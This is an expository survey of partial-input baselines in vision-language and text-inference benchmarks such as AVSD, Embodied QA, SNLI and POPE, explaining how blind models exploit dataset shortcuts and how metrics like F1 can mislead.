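Alamri, Cartillier and colleagues (2019), in *Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog*, collected conversations on 11,816 videos of people doing everyday things at home. The videos average about 30 seconds and come from Charades, for which crowd workers wrote short scripts that other workers acted out. In the new dataset, AVSD, the answerer watched the video and read its script. The questioner saw only three still frames, asked ten questions about what happened, and then wrote a summary. Answers average 9.4 words, compared with 2.9 in VisDial.

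A model gets the question, the video, its soundtrack and the dialogue history. The history begins with the script the actors performed, so a model without the video still has a short written account of what happens. As in VisDial, the model ranks 100 candidate answers, and only the recorded one counts as correct.

| Inputs | Reciprocal rank | Recall@1 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (answer prior) | 0.0785 | 1.66% | 28.54 |
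| Question | 0.3612 | 20.01% | 7.63 |
| Question, script | 0.3742 | 20.95% | 7.27 |
| Question, sound | 0.3594 | 19.46% | 7.58 |
| Question, video | 0.3936 | 22.32% | 6.86 |
| Question, history | 0.5040 | 32.76% | 4.72 |
| Question, history, video | 0.5341 | 36.22% | 4.41 |
| All four | 0.5303 | 35.65% | 4.39 |

On reciprocal rank, the question alone yields 62% of the best model's gain over the answer prior, and the question and history together yield 93%. The script adds only 0.013, so most of the history's benefit comes from the earlier questions and answers. Alamri and colleagues point out that 55.2% of questions contain words like "her" or "it", which a model can interpret only with the history.

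The candidate lists may also contribute. Most of the wrong candidates come from other conversations, so an answer that mentions the same objects as the earlier answers stands out. A model could exploit this without following the conversation. When Alamri and colleagues shuffled the question-answer pairs in the test dialogues, the model with the question and history still had a reciprocal rank of 0.4903, which preserves about 90% of the gain from the history.

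They conclude that models need all the inputs to perform best. The table supports this for the question, history and video, but hardly for sound, which lowers the best reciprocal rank and barely improves the mean rank. Even on questions with words like "hear" or "music", adding the video to the question improved the mean rank from 6.91 to 6.52, while adding the sound improved it only to 6.69. Perhaps the video often shows whether someone is talking or a television is on. The video helped most on questions about the order of events, where it improved the mean rank from 7.31 to 5.98.

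### How far text-only systems got

*Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (Yoshino, Hori and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018–19 competition that included AVSD. Teams could enter a text-only task, in which systems could use dialogues and written video descriptions, but no videos, during training or testing. Systems generated their own answers. The organisers measured the word overlap between each system's answers and six human answers to each question, and people rated the systems' answers from 1 to 5.

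The best system, which combined text and video, had an average rating of 3.49, compared with 2.85 for the organisers' baseline and 3.94 for the original human answers. Yoshino and colleagues don't report separate scores for the text-only entries, but they say language models trained on the questions and answers are still strong.

Schwartz, Schwing and Hazan (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Audio-Visual Scene-Aware Dialog*, measured this more directly on an early version of the dataset. The table gives their results on two measures of word overlap, METEOR and CIDEr. CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive phrases. "Attention" means that the model learns which parts of its inputs to focus on.

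| Model | Inputs | CIDEr | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | Question, history, video, sound | 0.766 | 0.117 |
| Simple model | Question | 0.815 | 0.121 |
| Simple model | Question, history | 0.843 | 0.122 |
| With attention | Question, history | 0.861 | 0.122 |
| With attention | Question, history, video | 0.908 | 0.125 |
| Final model | Question, history, video, sound | 0.941 | 0.128 |

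The question-only model beats a baseline that had every input. This shows that the baseline was weak, but not that the video is useless, because the models also differ in design, including the question-only model's larger question encoder. The two models with attention are a fairer comparison, and between them, adding video raises CIDEr by 0.047. Even so, the better of the two models given only the question and history reaches 91% of the final model's score.

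Schwartz and colleagues suggest several reasons for the high blind scores. Many videos show only one person, which makes "How many people are in the video?" easy to guess. Nearly all the activities take place indoors. Some questions contain their own answer, such as "this person is standing in a kitchen correct?"

Word-overlap scores also reward well-formed sentences, even false ones. If the reference answer is "the pillow is red", a system that writes "the pillow is white" matches three of the four words. In the same competition's track on text conversations, a program that always replied "I don't know what you mean" scored 2.87% on BLEU-4, a measure of matching word sequences, while the submitted systems scored between 1.01% and 1.83%.

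That happened when the organisers compared each reply with five human replies. With only one human reply, almost every system beat the constant reply. With more references, systems can get credit for different ways of answering, but a stock phrase is also more likely to resemble one of the references. The AVSD track used six references and had no constant-reply baseline, so it is unclear how much of a blind model's score depends on reading the question.

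The written descriptions make "text-only" ambiguous too. A system that receives a script or summary is closer to an oracle-input baseline than to a question-only baseline. A summary written after the tenth answer may also contain answers to earlier questions. AVSD results without the video are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers specify which texts the system received.

### Dialogues generated from scene descriptions

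Researchers can only estimate how many questions in human conversations require the image or the history. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2019) instead used a program to generate the conversations in *CLEVR-Dialog*. They used 85,000 images from CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each image comes with a complete list of its objects and their colours, shapes, sizes, materials and positions.

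The program plays both answerer and questioner. The answerer has the full list and starts with a caption, such as "A green object stands in front of a gray cylinder." The questioner fills in question templates from a partial list, which at first contains just the facts in the caption. It might ask for the shape of the green object, but not for the colour of the cylinder, which is already on its list, or for the material of a sphere that nobody has mentioned. The program looks up each answer in the full list and adds it to the partial one. The dialogue is complete after ten rounds.

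Generating the dialogue lets designers control properties that they could only measure afterwards in VisDial. Kottur and colleagues limited the share of each question type and kept questions that don't need the history below 20%. They also recorded the number of rounds since each object was last mentioned, which averages 3.2. None of these rules ensures per-question balance, so language priors can remain.

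The dataset has 29 possible answers, and a random choice among them is right 3.4% of the time. A random choice among answers that fit the type of question is right 33.4% of the time, because many questions have only two or three such answers, like "metal" and "rubber". Kottur and colleagues didn't test an answer prior, and these two chance levels are the closest equivalents, but neither accounts for how common each answer is. The table gives the accuracy of the trained models.

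| Model | Question | Question, history | Question, image | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 40.3% | 44.1% | 50.4% | 55.9% |
| Memory network | – | 44.2% | – | 59.6% |
| Hierarchical encoder | – | 45.9% | – | 63.3% |
| Module network | – | – | 56.6% | 68.0% |

The question-only model scores only 6.9 points above random guessing by question type. The best blind model, which also receives the history, closes 36% of the gap between that chance level and the best full model. The image therefore contributes much more here than in VisDial, where the corresponding share was 95%, although the metrics and starting points differ.

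The image and the history together also help more than the sum of their separate gains. In the late fusion model, the image adds 10.1 points to the question-only score and the history adds 3.8, but both together add 15.6. This makes sense for a question like "What about that cylinder?", where a model needs the history to work out which cylinder is meant and what to report about it, and the image to find the answer.

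As in VisDial, the measured value of the history depends on the model. The history adds 5.5 points to the late fusion model with the image, but 11.4 to the module network, whose full version has a component that links phrases like "that cylinder" to earlier mentions. Testing only late fusion would underestimate the history's value by about half.

The module network still scores 56.6% without the history, although more than 80% of the questions are designed to depend on it. If a question asks for the material of "that cylinder" and the model picks the wrong cylinder, it still has about an even chance of answering correctly. A model can therefore guess the answer even when the question was generated to require the history.

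### Finding the way without instructions

An agent that moves through a building makes a long series of choices, and each one can follow a habit learned in training. Thomason and colleagues tested three navigation tasks:

- Room-to-Room, where an agent follows written directions through photographs of real homes
- THOR-Nav, where it must approach a fridge, microwave or garbage can in a simulated kitchen
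- Embodied Question Answering (EQA), which Das, Datta and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Embodied Question Answering* and where an agent must find an object in a simulated house and answer a question about it

Every agent in the table also received its previous action and a list of available moves, which shows when a wall blocks the way. The results are for buildings not used in training. For EQA, the table gives the agent's remaining distance to the target after starting 30 steps away, so lower is better.

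| Agent | Room-to-Room success | THOR-Nav success | EQA distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.3% | 1.5% | 4.21 m |
| Neither vision nor language | 17.1% | 2.9% | 4.53 m |
| Vision only | 16.6% | 7.5% | 4.11 m |
| Language only | 22.1% | 3.5% | 4.64 m |
| Vision and language | 19.6% | 18.1% | 4.17 m |

In every task, an agent without vision or without language beats the baseline, and in two tasks it also beats the full agent. The Room-to-Room and THOR-Nav baselines move largely at random, but the EQA baseline is a simpler trained agent with all the inputs. Beating the EQA baseline is therefore more impressive, although the lead is only 10 centimetres.

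An agent can do fairly well without instructions because the training routes resemble one another. They rarely turn left straight after turning right, and they usually go forward for a similar number of steps. An agent can learn these patterns from its previous actions alone. With vision, it can also learn how buildings are usually laid out and which way routes tend to go. An agent with instructions but no images can follow the turn in "walk past the bar and turn right" and use the list of available moves to avoid walls.

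Wijmans, Datta and colleagues (2019) explain in *Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments with Point Cloud Perception* that EQA's testing procedure also helps trivial baselines. The test first moves the agent along the shortest path until it is 10, 30 or 50 steps from the target. When the agent takes over, it is often already facing the right way, so going forward works well, and walls keep it from overshooting by much. Even random moves bring the agent closer on average, because left and right turns tend to cancel out and there is no backward move.

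The results of Thomason and colleagues fit this explanation. From 10 steps away, the agent with neither vision nor language ended 0.89 metres from the target, closer than the full agent at 0.97 metres. From 50 steps away, the full agent ended closer, at 8.83 metres compared with 9.56.

The distance to the target also does not capture part of what vision contributes. Wijmans and colleagues found that vision generally made this distance worse but gave agents a better view of the target, reduced collisions and improved their answers.

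The Room-to-Room result depends on the training method. The agents in the table always followed the correct route during training, whatever they predicted. Thomason and colleagues also trained agents that followed their own choices and so learned from their mistakes. In unfamiliar homes, the full agent then succeeded 21.8% of the time, while the language-only agent (13.9%) and the vision-only agent (13.3%) no longer beat the simple baseline.

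However, the language-only agent from the original training has a success rate of 22.1%, so the best agent without images does as well in unfamiliar homes as the best agent with them. In homes that appeared in training, vision clearly helps. The full agent reached 38.6% there, compared with 30.6% for the best agent that lacked an input.

### Blindfolded answers in Embodied QA

In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) tested whether agents needed to explore the house to answer EQA's questions, such as "What color is the car?" One of their question-only models finds the same question in the training data, or the most similar one, and gives its most common answer. Another, the bag-of-words model, averages numerical representations of the question's words and feeds the result to a simple classifier.

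The table compares the blind models with two published agents, PACMAN and NMC, at three starting distances from the target. The blind models don't move through the house, so their scores don't depend on the distance.

| System | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant class | 17.15% | 17.15% | 17.15% |
| Most similar training question | 48.45% | 48.45% | 48.45% |
| Bag of words | 50.34% | 50.34% | 50.34% |
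| PACMAN's question encoder alone | 46.07% | 46.07% | 46.07% |
| PACMAN | 50.21% | 42.26% | 40.76% |
| NMC | 53.58% | 46.21% | 44.32% |

Only NMC beats the bag-of-words model, and only when it starts 10 steps from the target. All but six of the 933 test questions also occur in the training data, so a model can memorise the usual answer to each. The low dominant-class score does not reveal this shortcut.

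EQA had tried to prevent this by dropping questions with predictable answers, defined as those with a normalised entropy below 0.5. Normalised entropy is 0 if a question always has the same answer and 1 if all its answers are equally common. The limit is loose, because a question with two possible answers split 85% to 15% has a normalised entropy of 0.61 and would stay in the dataset, although a blind model could answer it correctly 85% of the time.

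Anand and colleagues conclude that the agents use their surroundings ineffectively and that the surroundings even make their answers worse. That fairly describes the complete agents, but the images can be informative. When Anand and colleagues gave PACMAN's answering component the last five images from the correct route, it scored 55.9%, almost ten points more than its question encoder alone. The complete agents apparently lose this advantage by stopping in the wrong place and answering from unhelpful images.

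Thomason and colleagues found a larger benefit on an expanded version of EQA. With images from the correct route, the full model scored 64.0%, compared with 48.8% for the question alone and 44.2% for the images alone. The image-only score is high partly because the route ends at the object the question is about, so the choice of images already gives a clue to the question.

They also tested IQUAD, a dataset whose designers randomised the simulated scenes to make answers harder to guess. The question-only model scored 41.7%, the same as the dominant-class baseline, and the image-only model scored 43.5%. The full model scored 88.3%, which suggests that randomisation removed most single-input shortcuts without making the task too hard.

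Several of EQA's creators adopted the blindfold baselines in their next dataset, which they built with Wijmans. It has 1,136 questions about scans of real homes, and the agent is tested in homes it has not seen before. On the 130 validation questions, the best model with images scored 46.2% and the bag-of-words model scored 38.3%, a difference of about ten questions.

### Choosing what to compare with

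Chance and the dominant-class baseline would have made every EQA agent look successful. The results of Wijmans and colleagues show why the choice of blind model matters as well. They tested two kinds of question encoder, with and without colour images:

| Question encoder | Without images | With images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 32.8% | 40.0% | 7.2 points |
| Bag of words | 38.3% | 46.2% | 7.9 points |

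Images appear to add 7 to 8 points when the models compared share an encoder, but only 1.7 when the recurrent model with images is compared with the bag-of-words model without them. Researchers should therefore measure an input's contribution by removing it from their own architecture and retraining, and use the strongest blind model available to measure how much of the benchmark a blind model can solve. Reporting both results alongside chance performance lets readers distinguish a weak model from an easy dataset.

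The navigation results show why Thomason and colleagues recommend testing vision and language separately. In THOR-Nav, the vision-only agent had a success rate of 7.5%, while the language-only agent's 3.5% would by itself have suggested a task with few shortcuts. In Room-to-Room with the original training, the language-only agent did better than the vision-only agent. Testing only vision or only language would have missed the stronger shortcut in one of these tasks.

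Newer agents have the same problem. Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Answering Without Arriving*, tested a pretrained vision-language model on 800 questions about simulated houses. As an agent, it never reached its target in 200 attempts and moved about one metre on average, yet it answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. The same model without images scored 45.4%, while chance was 33.0%.

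The totals are nearly identical, but the scores differ widely by question type. On questions about whether something was present, the model scored 57.5% without images and 40.7% as an agent. On questions about whether an object had gone out of view, it scored 36.3% without images and 61.8% as an agent. The agent hardly moved, so it is unlikely to have seen most of these objects disappear, and its images may just have changed how it guessed. The version without images was also told which room the target was in, so the comparison changes more than one input.

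When Garg and colleagues gave the model selected images from the correct route, its score rose to 57.4%. Roughly two fifths of that gain comes from questions about how many rooms the robot had entered. In 69 of these 116 questions, the number of images supplied equalled the correct answer, so a program that counted the images but ignored their content would score 59.5%, compared with the model's 68.1%. Garg and colleagues recommend fixing the number of images regardless of the answer and comparing real images with versions with their content removed.

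## What a weak or strong partial-input baseline does not prove

A low blind score does not prove that a dataset is sound, nor does a high one prove that models trained on it ignore the image. Researchers tested both points most directly in text inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). A hypothesis-only baseline, the counterpart of a question-only baseline, reads just the hypothesis.

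SNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, has about 570,000 sentence pairs. The premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. The classifier could do this because the workers' wording contained clues to the label. To contradict a caption, they often used words like "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write a neutral hypothesis, they often added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick", and neutral hypotheses tended to be longer.

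### A weak baseline does not clear a dataset

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber built flawed datasets that look sound when tested with a hypothesis-only baseline. For the first, they made three copies of every SNLI pair, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the label itself. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" then appears once with each label, so no hypothesis-only model can beat 33% chance accuracy. A model given both sentences can score 100% by copying the label from the premise.

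A premise-only baseline would find this pattern immediately. In a second dataset, Feng and colleagues therefore hid the label in two code words, one in each sentence:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

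Each row and column contains every label once, so one code word alone leaves all three labels equally likely. If the dataset consists of just these nine combinations, neither partial-input baseline can beat 33%, while a full model can score 100%. These scores follow from the design, so nobody needs to train a model to check them. If the code words are in ordinary SNLI sentences, a hypothesis-only model can still use the old clues in the wording, but it can't detect the new pattern.

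The same thing can happen with a question and an image. Suppose a benchmark has 400 yes/no questions. Half start with "Is there" and half with "Can you see", and half of the photographs are wide and half are tall. By some accident of data collection, the answers look like this:

| | Wide photograph | Tall photograph |
|---|---|---|
| **"Is there"** | 100 yes, 0 no | 0 yes, 100 no |
| **"Can you see"** | 0 yes, 100 no | 100 yes, 0 no |

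This pattern is an exclusive or. Each opening has 100 "yes" and 100 "no" answers, and so does each shape, so P(yes|q) and P(yes|v) are both 0.5 and neither single-input baseline can beat 50%. But P(yes|q, v) is always 0 or 1, so a model that uses both features can score 100% without recognising any objects. The dataset is also balanced, both overall and for each question. If the pattern held for only 80% of the items in each cell, the partial-input baselines would still score 50%, and a full model could reach 80%.

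Legitimate visual questions can have the same structure. Suppose the questions are "Is the lamp on?" and "Is the lamp off?", and the lamp is on in half of the photographs. A model now has to check the lamp, which is what the benchmark should test. But the table of answers looks the same, so partial-input scores can't distinguish the two datasets.

Real datasets contain weaker patterns of this kind. Feng and colleagues trained the language model BERT on SNLI. It scored 88.28% with the premise and the hypothesis, 70.10% with only the hypothesis, and 74.6% with the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise. The gain from adding the noun equals 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these pairs, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The correct label is "contradiction", apparently because people near cameras in SNLI are usually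 smiling.

The added noun can sometimes help a person, although Feng and colleagues treat it as useless. In another of their examples, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys", so a person could reasonably guess that the train is a toy. The 15% therefore probably includes some sensible inferences as well as accidental patterns.

Shared words are a clearer example, because a model has to compare the two sentences to notice them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI with more varied texts. Among the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, 2,158 are labelled "entailment" and 261 are not. They wrote test pairs that share words in this way but are not entailments, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Four models trained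 on MNLI, including BERT, were right less than 10% of the time on most types of these pairs, where chance is 50%, but nearly always right on similar pairs for which "entailment" is correct.

Another text-inference dataset, SICK, shows how a hypothesis-only baseline can miss a shortcut that depends on both sentences. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, such a model scored 56.87% on SICK, the same as always giving the most common label. But Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that word overlap between the two sentences is among the features that predict SICK's labels well.

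Visual question answering has similar shortcuts. One rule that Dancette and colleagues found in VQA v2 predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. The rule matched 31 validation questions and was right for 27. Two models with access to the images, UpDown and ViLBERT, answered "skateboarding" all 31 times, including the four times that answer was wrong. The question-only model never did, and usually answered "baseball". Scene context can also be a shortcut, for instance if a model answers that there is a fork whenever the image contains a dining table.

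### A strong baseline does not show what the full model uses

Gururangan and colleagues used their hypothesis-only classifier to split SNLI's test set into easy pairs, which it labelled correctly, and hard pairs, which it did not. Three models given both sentences scored between 92% and 93% on the easy pairs and between 69% and 73% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that these models relied heavily on clues in the hypothesis.

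The drop in accuracy on the hard pairs fits that conclusion, but those pairs may also be harder for other reasons. They are the pairs the classifier got wrong, so a model that only copied its guesses would score 0% on them. The full models got about 70% right, which suggests that they also made considerable use of the premise.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore the premise by changing it. They trained one RoBERTa model on full SNLI pairs, which scored 91%, and another on the hypotheses alone, which scored 70%. They selected test pairs that were probably easy to guess, because either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled them correctly. For 300 of these pairs, they rewrote the premise so that the same hypothesis needed a different label.

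For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally followed a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field, so the label was "contradiction". In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label becomes "entailment". One researcher edited the premises, and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended answers. They agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

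A model that kept following the clues in the hypothesis would give the old label and score close to zero. The full model's accuracy on the edited pairs was much higher:

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Srikanth and Rudinger also edited 300 examples from a related task, in which a third sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The full model scored 75% and 76% on the two types of change, where chance is 50%.

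Accuracy was only 42% for pairs changed from neutral to entailment, although they describe it as consistently above 70%. Each group has only 50 pairs, so the 42% figure is uncertain by about seven points, but it is still far below the others. The model often kept the old label "neutral" in this group, so the wording of the hypothesis probably still influenced it. The published figures are also the best of five training runs.

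Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that full models might be ignoring the rest of the input, but doesn't prove it. McCoy and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because a model that checks for shared words is using the premise, though not as intended. The word-counting model, which received both sentences, scored only 16% on the edited SNLI pairs, so the edits did not introduce obvious giveaway words. But such a model mostly adds up evidence from separate words and phrases, so its low score doesn't rule out shortcuts that depend on comparing the sentences.

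Newer language models make partial-input scores even harder to interpret, because they can infer the missing input. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options from text-only exams without the questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

The researchers then read 180 of the written explanations that three models gave for their ARC answers. Some relied on superficial cues. For a question about demonstrating a chemical reaction that gives off heat, one model picked the car engine because the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the right answer.

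Often, though, the models tried to guess the missing question. Their guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time when they answered correctly, compared with 9% when they answered incorrectly. A model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen the exams in training. Still, the results suggest that some success without the question comes from knowledge and reasoning that the exam is meant to test.

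That defence is weaker for a benchmark about images, because inferring what a photograph probably shows may be good reasoning, but it doesn't use the photograph.

### Two separate hints can beat both baselines

A model that beats both the question-only and the image-only baseline may never relate the question to the image. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes/no questions. The wording alone reveals the answer to 400 of them, the image alone reveals the answer to another 400, and neither alone offers a clue to the remaining 200. Each single-input baseline gets 400 right and guesses correctly on half of the other 600, scoring 70%. A model that uses whichever clue is available gets 800 right and guesses correctly on half of the other 200, scoring 90%.

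Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call such a model multimodally additive. The score it gives to an answer, for a text *t* and an image *v*, is the sum of two parts that each depend on one input:

f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)

Their method, EMAP, takes a trained model and finds the additive function that comes closest to it. It runs the model on every combination of the *N* texts and *N* images in a test set, including those that don't belong together. The new score for a matching pair *i* is

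f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = Tᵢ + Vᵢ − M

where Tᵢ is the average score of text *i* across all images, Vᵢ is the average score of image *i* across all texts, and M is the average across all *N*² combinations. Subtracting M keeps the overall average from counting twice. (One equation in the paper has a plus sign before M, but its algorithm and worked example subtract it.) If accuracy stays the same with the new scores, the model's accuracy doesn't depend on interactions between text and image.

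In the exclusive-or example, a perfect model might score "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. Each question gets +1 with half of the photographs and −1 with the other half, so its average is zero. The average for each photograph and the average for the whole set are also zero, so every new score is zero and accuracy falls to chance.

Hessel and Lee applied EMAP to LXMERT on VQA v2 and on GQA, another balanced set of questions about images. They then tested the best of several models on seven tasks that use posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit. The table shows five of the nine results. The measures differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

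| Task | Best single-input model | Full model | After EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 44.3 | 70.3 | 40.5 |
| GQA | 41.1 | 60.3 | 41.0 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 73.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| Popularity of Reddit posts | 61.1 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| How a tweet's text and image relate | 47.2 | 53.4 | 51.0 |

EMAP lowered LXMERT's accuracy by about 30 points on VQA v2 and 19 on GQA, to no better than a text-only model's, so LXMERT does combine the two inputs on those datasets. EMAP made practically no difference on six of the seven social media tasks. On the seventh, which is about how a tweet's text and image relate, it lowered the score by 2.4 points.

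Beating a simpler model doesn't prove that a model has learned interactions between its inputs. On the sentiment task, the best model beat the text-only model by 7.8 points and a simple additive model by 4.8. But its own additive version scored almost the same, so the gain probably came from processing each input better.

An additive model can solve some tasks that require both inputs. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if the question has one feature and the image has another, and each feature occurs independently in half of the items. Always answering "no" scores 75%, and neither single-input baseline can do better. But an additive model can give one point for each feature, answer "yes" at two points, and score 100%. With one yes/no feature per input, there are 16 possible rules, and additive models can reproduce all but two, exclusive or and its opposite. So even the 10.9 points that remain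 in GuessWhat?! after subtracting the separate gains don't prove that the answerer compared the question with the target.

A large drop after EMAP shows that the model combines its inputs, but the shortcut based on the shape of the photograph would cause the same drop. The averages also include the model's scores for unnatural combinations, such as a question about a woman's coat with a picture of an empty beach, and these scores may mean little. Hessel and Lee stress that their results describe particular models on particular datasets and don't show what kind of reasoning a task requires.

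### Measuring how models combine text and images

Recent studies estimate how much of the information behind a model's answers comes from the text alone, from the image alone, from either one, or only from the two together. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, did this for 26 open models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The models used more information that requires both text and image on POPE and MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, than on PMC-VQA, which has medical images, and Reefknot, which tests for hallucinations. The text alone mattered more on the last two. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) found the same split in 20 models and grouped MMMU with the benchmarks that depend more on text.

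On POPE and MMBench, models that used more information from the question and image combined tended to be more accurate (rank correlations of about 0.75) and to lose more accuracy without the image. But the method uses only the models' predictions, not the correct answers, and it doesn't distinguish a legitimate combination from a shortcut. For example, a model that guesses an object from its usual surroundings also combines the question with the image. Xiu and colleagues replace the missing input with noise instead of retraining the model, so their estimates also depend on how the model handles unfamiliar input.

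Conclusions about individual questions are even less secure. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, had people label 3,000 questions from three benchmarks according to whether the text was enough, the image was enough, either was enough, or both were necessary. The researchers tried to predict these labels from how often models answered correctly with each input. Simple differences in accuracy gave the right label for 41.5% of the questions, where chance is 25%. The researchers' own method did best, at 61.3%. The human labels are also uncertain, because they depend on what the annotators knew.

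### What a strong blind score does prove

If a question-only model scores 70% on a benchmark, a 70% score doesn't by itself demonstrate vision, whether the question-only model used a crude language prior or sophisticated reasoning. But this doesn't show that another model with the same score ignores the image. The two models may both be right on as few as 40% of the questions, so the second could be getting many of its answers from the image.

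Researchers can test whether a model uses the image by changing the image and keeping the question the same. Srikanth and Rudinger did the equivalent with premises, and the paired photographs in VQA v2 make it possible with images.

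## POPE: a balanced yes/no test with a shortcut inside the image

POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a photograph, using questions like "Is there a chair in the image?" Li, Du and colleagues designed it to measure how often models report objects that aren't there (*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2023). Researchers had previously looked for such objects in captions, but the results depended on how they worded the request. With one instruction, 10.5% of the objects that the model LLaVA mentioned were not in the picture, compared with 18.8% for another instruction of similar meaning.

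### Choosing the absent objects

POPE uses 500 photographs from COCO and asks six questions about each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. It has three versions of 3,000 questions, which choose the absent objects differently:

- Random: any three of COCO's 80 categories that are missing from the photograph
- Popular: the three most common objects in the dataset that are missing from the photograph
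- Adversarial: the three missing objects that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph, such as a refrigerator for a kitchen that has none

The questions about present objects are the same in all three versions, as Neuhaus and Hein (2025) note in *RePOPE*, so differences between a model's scores come from the questions about absent objects.

POPE has exactly as many "yes" answers as "no" answers overall, whereas GuessWhat?! is only approximately balanced. Each photograph also has equal numbers of both, so an image-only baseline can't beat 50%. But POPE doesn't balance the answers to each question. In the popular version, the absent objects all come from a few very common categories, so the answer to a question about a less common object, such as a toaster, is almost certainly "yes". A question-only model trained on these questions could learn this pattern.

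### How an always-"yes" model scores

POPE's main metric is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects for which it says "yes". F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "yes" for a fraction π of the questions, a model that always says "yes" has an accuracy and precision of π, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). The table compares this model with a hypothetical one that correctly answers 90% of the questions about present objects and 90% of those about absent ones.

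| Correct answers that are "yes" | Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of "yes" given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% right | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | Always "yes" | 10% | 10% | 100% | 18.2% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% right | 90% | 50% | 90% | 64.3% | 18% |
| 90% | Always "yes" | 90% | 90% | 100% | 94.7% | 100% |
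| 90% | 90% right | 90% | 98.8% | 90% | 94.2% | 82% |

The imaginary model is equally good on all three datasets, but its precision ranges from 50% to 98.8%. When 90% of the correct answers are "yes", it has a lower F1 than the model that always answers "yes".

Even though POPE's correct answers are split equally between "yes" and "no", always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 66.7%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin and zero for always answering "no". MultiModal-GPT, one of the models Li and colleagues tested, answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial versions. LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to more than 95% of the questions in every version, and their F1 scores of 67% to 69% are barely above 66.7%.

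Li and colleagues therefore also report the share of "yes" answers. On a balanced test, this share and the accuracy are enough to work out both types of error:

recall = accuracy + share of "yes" − 50%

false "yes" rate = share of "yes" − accuracy + 50%

For InstructBLIP, the best model in the original study, accuracy fell from 88.7% in the random version to 81.4% in the popular version and 74.4% in the adversarial version, while the share of "yes" answers rose from 55.2% to 62.6% and 69.0%. Its false "yes" rate, the share of questions about absent objects that it answered "yes", was therefore 16.5%, 31.2% and 44.6%, while its recall stayed between 93% and 94%.

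Accuracy alone can hide a change in how a model answers. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that extra training changed the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B by only 0.3 points in the popular version, although the model answered "yes" more often in all three versions. In the adversarial version, recall rose by 13.9 points and precision fell by 15.0.

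The share of "yes" answers can also reveal a scoring error. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) scored the same LLaVA-1.5-7B outputs in two ways. Based on the answers the model actually gave, it answered "yes" to 45.2% of the adversarial questions and had an F1 of 82.2%. Based on the model's scores for two spellings of "yes" and "no" that it never produced, the share rose to 76.0% and F1 fell to 76.1%. In another test, a fault in reading the text output gave InstructBLIP an F1 of exactly 66.67% in all three versions of POPE, the score for always answering "yes".

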